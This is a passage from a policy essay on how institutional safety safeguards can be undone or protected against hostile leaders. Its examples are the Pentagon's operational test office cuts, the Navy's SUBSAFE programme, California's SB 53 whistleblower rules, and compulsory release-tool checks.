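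The table ranks safeguards by what a hostile leader would have to do to undo them, starting with the easiest.

| What the leader has to do | What it undoes | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Give a speech | Customs and informal expectations | Supervisors who carry on as before |
| Issue a memorandum | Guidance, ethical principles, a company's own safety policy | Usually nobody |
| Reorganise | Reporting lines and the independence of internal offices | Usually nobody, but it takes longer |
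| Cut posts or money | An office's capacity to do its work | Whoever approves the budget |
| Change a statute | Legal duties, and offices that exist by law | Either house of Congress, or the president |

A chief executive can usually do everything above the last row of the table with, at most, the board's consent. This is why Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause and xAI could change firm promises into things it "may" do.

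A leader can also weaken a safeguard without repealing it. The Pentagon's AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, used to report to the deputy secretary, according to GAO. In August 2025 the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, and five months later Hegseth told that under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board. The tenets have not changed, but the people responsible for them now answer to the official whose board can waive them.

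### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the Senate voted for it 91 to 5, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests.

The director has strong legal protections, none of which David Lochridge had at OceanGate. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the statute that sets them out. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for any removal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see any test records, and can take concerns to the secretary without anyone's approval.

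Hegseth got round these protections without changing the statute. On 27 May 2025 he ordered the office to drop its "non-statutory or redundant functions". He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). (The breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, perhaps because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished. Even on that count, the office lost two thirds of its posts.)

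Remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The office also lost its senior deputies, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals. It closed two units, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts. Its list of programmes to oversee had fallen from 265 to 173, partly because some programmes had finished testing and the department had cancelled or merged others. Even with the shorter list, there were almost four programmes for every post, compared with two or three before the cuts.

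The office's coverage is thinnest on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets the armed forces skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. This doesn't prove that coverage fell, because Congress already saw a need in 2024 to spend $10.6 million on expanding it. But the fast track is outside the office's formal mandate, and staff feared that the services could use it to avoid tests the law requires. A law can lose much of its effect when work moves to a route it doesn't name.

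GAO concluded that the cuts make troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Defense News points out that GAO did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

Hegseth ordered the cuts himself, so his rhetoric can't explain them. In November 2025, more than five months later, he made a fairly candid trade-off claim: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If programme managers now listen less to testers, the loss of staff and senior deputies is at least as likely a cause as that statement.

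Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The statute already required "sufficient professional staff" when Hegseth made his cuts, but a secretary can always claim that 30 people are sufficient. A numerical requirement would be harder to evade. One assessor for every three programmes, for example, would mean 58 assessors for 173 programmes. A secretary could still shorten the list of programmes, so Congress would also have to specify which ones belong on it.

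Congress could also turn more of the Pentagon's own rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would do this for the department's review of autonomous weapons. It would require operators to be able to intervene and set up a repository of failures and near misses. But the committee also wants the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it gave the job of checking their reliability to the test office that Hegseth had cut. The two chambers still had to agree on a text in October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared this draft with the version the House had passed.

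### Separating standards from the schedule

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, protects technical standards from managers who are behind schedule. It began after the Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that this implied more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, workers had treated the standards for non-nuclear parts as goals so that they could finish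 on time.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three independent groups. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to waive them. A safety office audits the work. A manager who is behind schedule therefore can't approve a waiver for their own submarine. The Navy also won't certify a submarine without signed records of the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

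Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The drop is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it, because submarines also improved in other ways and the earlier average includes vessels from the First World War.

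SUBSAFE also weakened for a time, although Sullivan mentions no leader who attacked it. In the mid-1980s reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff were again starting to treat standards as goals. This looks like the drift Rasmussen described. Separating the three roles did not prevent it but made it easier to catch, because a newly independent audit office helped expose the problem. The Navy then tightened the programme before it lost a certified submarine.

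It is less clear how SUBSAFE would fare under a hostile leader. The Navy created the programme by letter and keeps its requirements in a manual, so a secretary could presumably rewrite them by memorandum. The programme may have lasted partly because many designers and senior managers go aboard during sea trials, and could die with the crew if they had skipped a necessary inspection. The people who approve a targeting system face no such risk if it mislabels a building.

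An institution can also know about such a programme without copying it. NASA (2002) studied SUBSAFE and listed rare waivers and independent compliance checks among its strengths. The interim report is dated 20 December 2002, the month before Columbia took off on its last flight.

Under the same idea, the department would let someone whose performance rating doesn't depend on the launch date decide whether to shorten the Pentagon engineer's two-week test. Hegseth's Pace-Setting Projects, with their monthly progress reports, tend toward the opposite arrangement.

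### Protected reporting

An employee who sees a leader dismantling a safeguard can report it, and the law can penalize retaliation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

The penalties are also weak. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the fine for violating these protections at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. Employees can sue, but they can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Such sums would matter little to a large AI company. A court order to reinstate someone might matter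 more, especially if colleagues are watching whether the person comes back.

The effect of a report is also uncertain. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, so an engineer who reports a reckless but legal launch could keep their job and still change nothing. Lochridge's complaint to a federal regulator about the Titan also changed nothing. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires employers who dismiss a whistleblower to justify the dismissal. It covers reports about breaches of the AI Act, but it too is mainly about breaches of law.

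There is no official count of how often employees used SB 53 in 2026. The attorney general's first anonymised summaries are not due until January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the law exempts employees' reports from public records requests (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). This secrecy protects the people who report, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone acted on their reports.

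A former xAI engineer is suing the company, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His suit may rest on older employment law. Protection against dismissal does little for people who have decided to leave, and the best-known warnings of 2026 came from Coxon and Robinson, who had already resigned.

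### Software checks, training and professional codes

A company can also build a test into its release tool, the software that delivers new versions to users. If the tool blocks any version without a recorded test result, an engineer can't quietly skip the test, even if the chief executive opposes it.

An administrator can turn off such a check in minutes. Uber, for instance, disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The check is more useful if turning it off requires a second person from outside the product team and automatically notifies the reviewers. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that practical tools rarely bring conduct into line with policy unless leaders are committed or outsiders apply pressure.

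In the worked example with bunched costs, how long a compulsory check must last depends on when *p* recovers. Suppose a hostile speech has lowered *p* to 0.6, testing has collapsed to 20%, and the release tool then forces everyone to test. If the company removes the check while *p* is still 0.6, the left side is 2.4 + 6 = 8.4, and 90% keep testing at first. But with 90% testing, the left side falls to 7.8 and testing collapses again. If *p* has recovered to 0.8 by the time the company removes the check, testing settles at 90%. A temporary check can therefore repair a norm after the hostile leader has gone, but the check has to stay in place while that leader remains.

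Training is harder for a leader to undo once people have had it, though the leader can stop training newcomers. SUBSAFE's annual training includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind the audience that people were dying as it happened. According to Duryea's *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, everyone from new workers to three-star admirals must pass a test. Training admirals too is sensible because senior people are the ones who can waive the rules. But the Navy's complacency in the 1980s and NASA's experience with Challenger show that well-trained engineers can drift away from safe practices.

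Professional codes are probably weaker still for AI staff. A doctor who breaks a medical code can lose their licence to practise, and a hospital can't restore it. Most software engineers don't need a licence, so their employer has more power over their careers than their profession does. A code can still give an engineer a respectable reason to refuse, which may help when colleagues privately agree.

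### Whether support works as well as hostility

Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa from 1987 to 1999, is the usual example of a chief executive whose support for safety worked. He made workers' safety his first priority, and injuries fell steeply. But he could also promote, dismiss and invest to support that priority, so the effect of his words is as hard to isolate as the effect of Hegseth's. The years after he left are better evidence of what kept injuries down. If injuries stayed low under successors with other priorities, the routines he established would be much of the reason, but a rebound would suggest that the company had depended on him.

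Leaders may influence conduct about as much when they support a norm as when they attack it. In the laboratory firms, leaders who asked for honesty seemed to have at least as much influence as those who asked for high numbers, and Lynch's soldiers reported better conduct after their sergeants' training sessions. Neither result shows how long the effect lasts.

However, destroying an institution is quicker than building one. The test office's authorised posts fell to 30 within about a month, and seven months later it had regained only 15. Hegseth was still in charge during that time, so a supportive secretary might rebuild the office faster. But they would still need time to find people who understand electronic warfare, and longer to persuade them that the next secretary won't dismiss them.

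### Objections to making safeguards hard to remove

A rule that is hard to remove can outlive its usefulness. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's testing policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The department fully agreed with seven and partly with five, but according to the Office of Senator Warren it had addressed none of them by August 2026. The department could have changed most of these policies itself, so inertia can preserve an outdated rule even without a statute. Still, a statute that set the length of the engineer's test at two weeks would be a mistake, because a better test might take two days. It would be wiser for the statute to specify who decides whether the testing is adequate and what they must disclose.

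Review dates can also clear out useless rules, but a rule should stay in force after its review unless somebody gives reasons for dropping it. In 2016 Congress gave the test director's duty to publish an annual report an end date of January 2021. It later extended this to 2025 and then to 2026, before removing it in 2021. If the 2026 date had stayed in place, the duty would have expired on 31 January 2026, three weeks after Hegseth issued his AI strategy, without any action by him.

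An independent office with a secure budget could also spend decades on the symbolic compliance that Kroll and colleagues warn about if its staff lack curiosity. An outside team could check for this by planting ten known faults in a system and counting how many the office finds. If it finds two, it needs better people or methods, even if its reports look impressive. Safety staff also need rank, because programme managers can ignore a junior official who finds all ten. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior roles, the kind of position the test office lost.

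The most serious objection is that resistance is undemocratic, because Hegseth answers to an elected president and the engineers and testers who resist him are not accountable to voters. If officials could block every change they thought unsafe, voters could not remove a bad rule by electing new leaders, and Petraeus could not have lifted his subordinates' extra restrictions in Afghanistan. But members of Congress are also elected, and a secretary who ignores a statute overrides their decision.

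The leader should be able to waive rules that Congress has left to the department, but only publicly. Each waiver would name the person who approved it, give the reason and expire on a set date. Secret details could go in a classified annex. Having to sign such a document may make leaders who only want to sound tough hesitate, with little downside for those who believe a test is useless.

The test office's statute already requires something close to this. The director's annual report must assess any waivers of testing requirements and the concerns they raised. On a plain reading, that includes waivers by the Barrier Removal Board, at least for the weapons and equipment the office oversees. The report for the 2026 fiscal year is due by 31 January 2027. Congress must receive an unclassified version, but the statute does not explicitly require the office to put it online. By the end of July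 2026, the Pentagon had taken all the earlier reports off the office's website.
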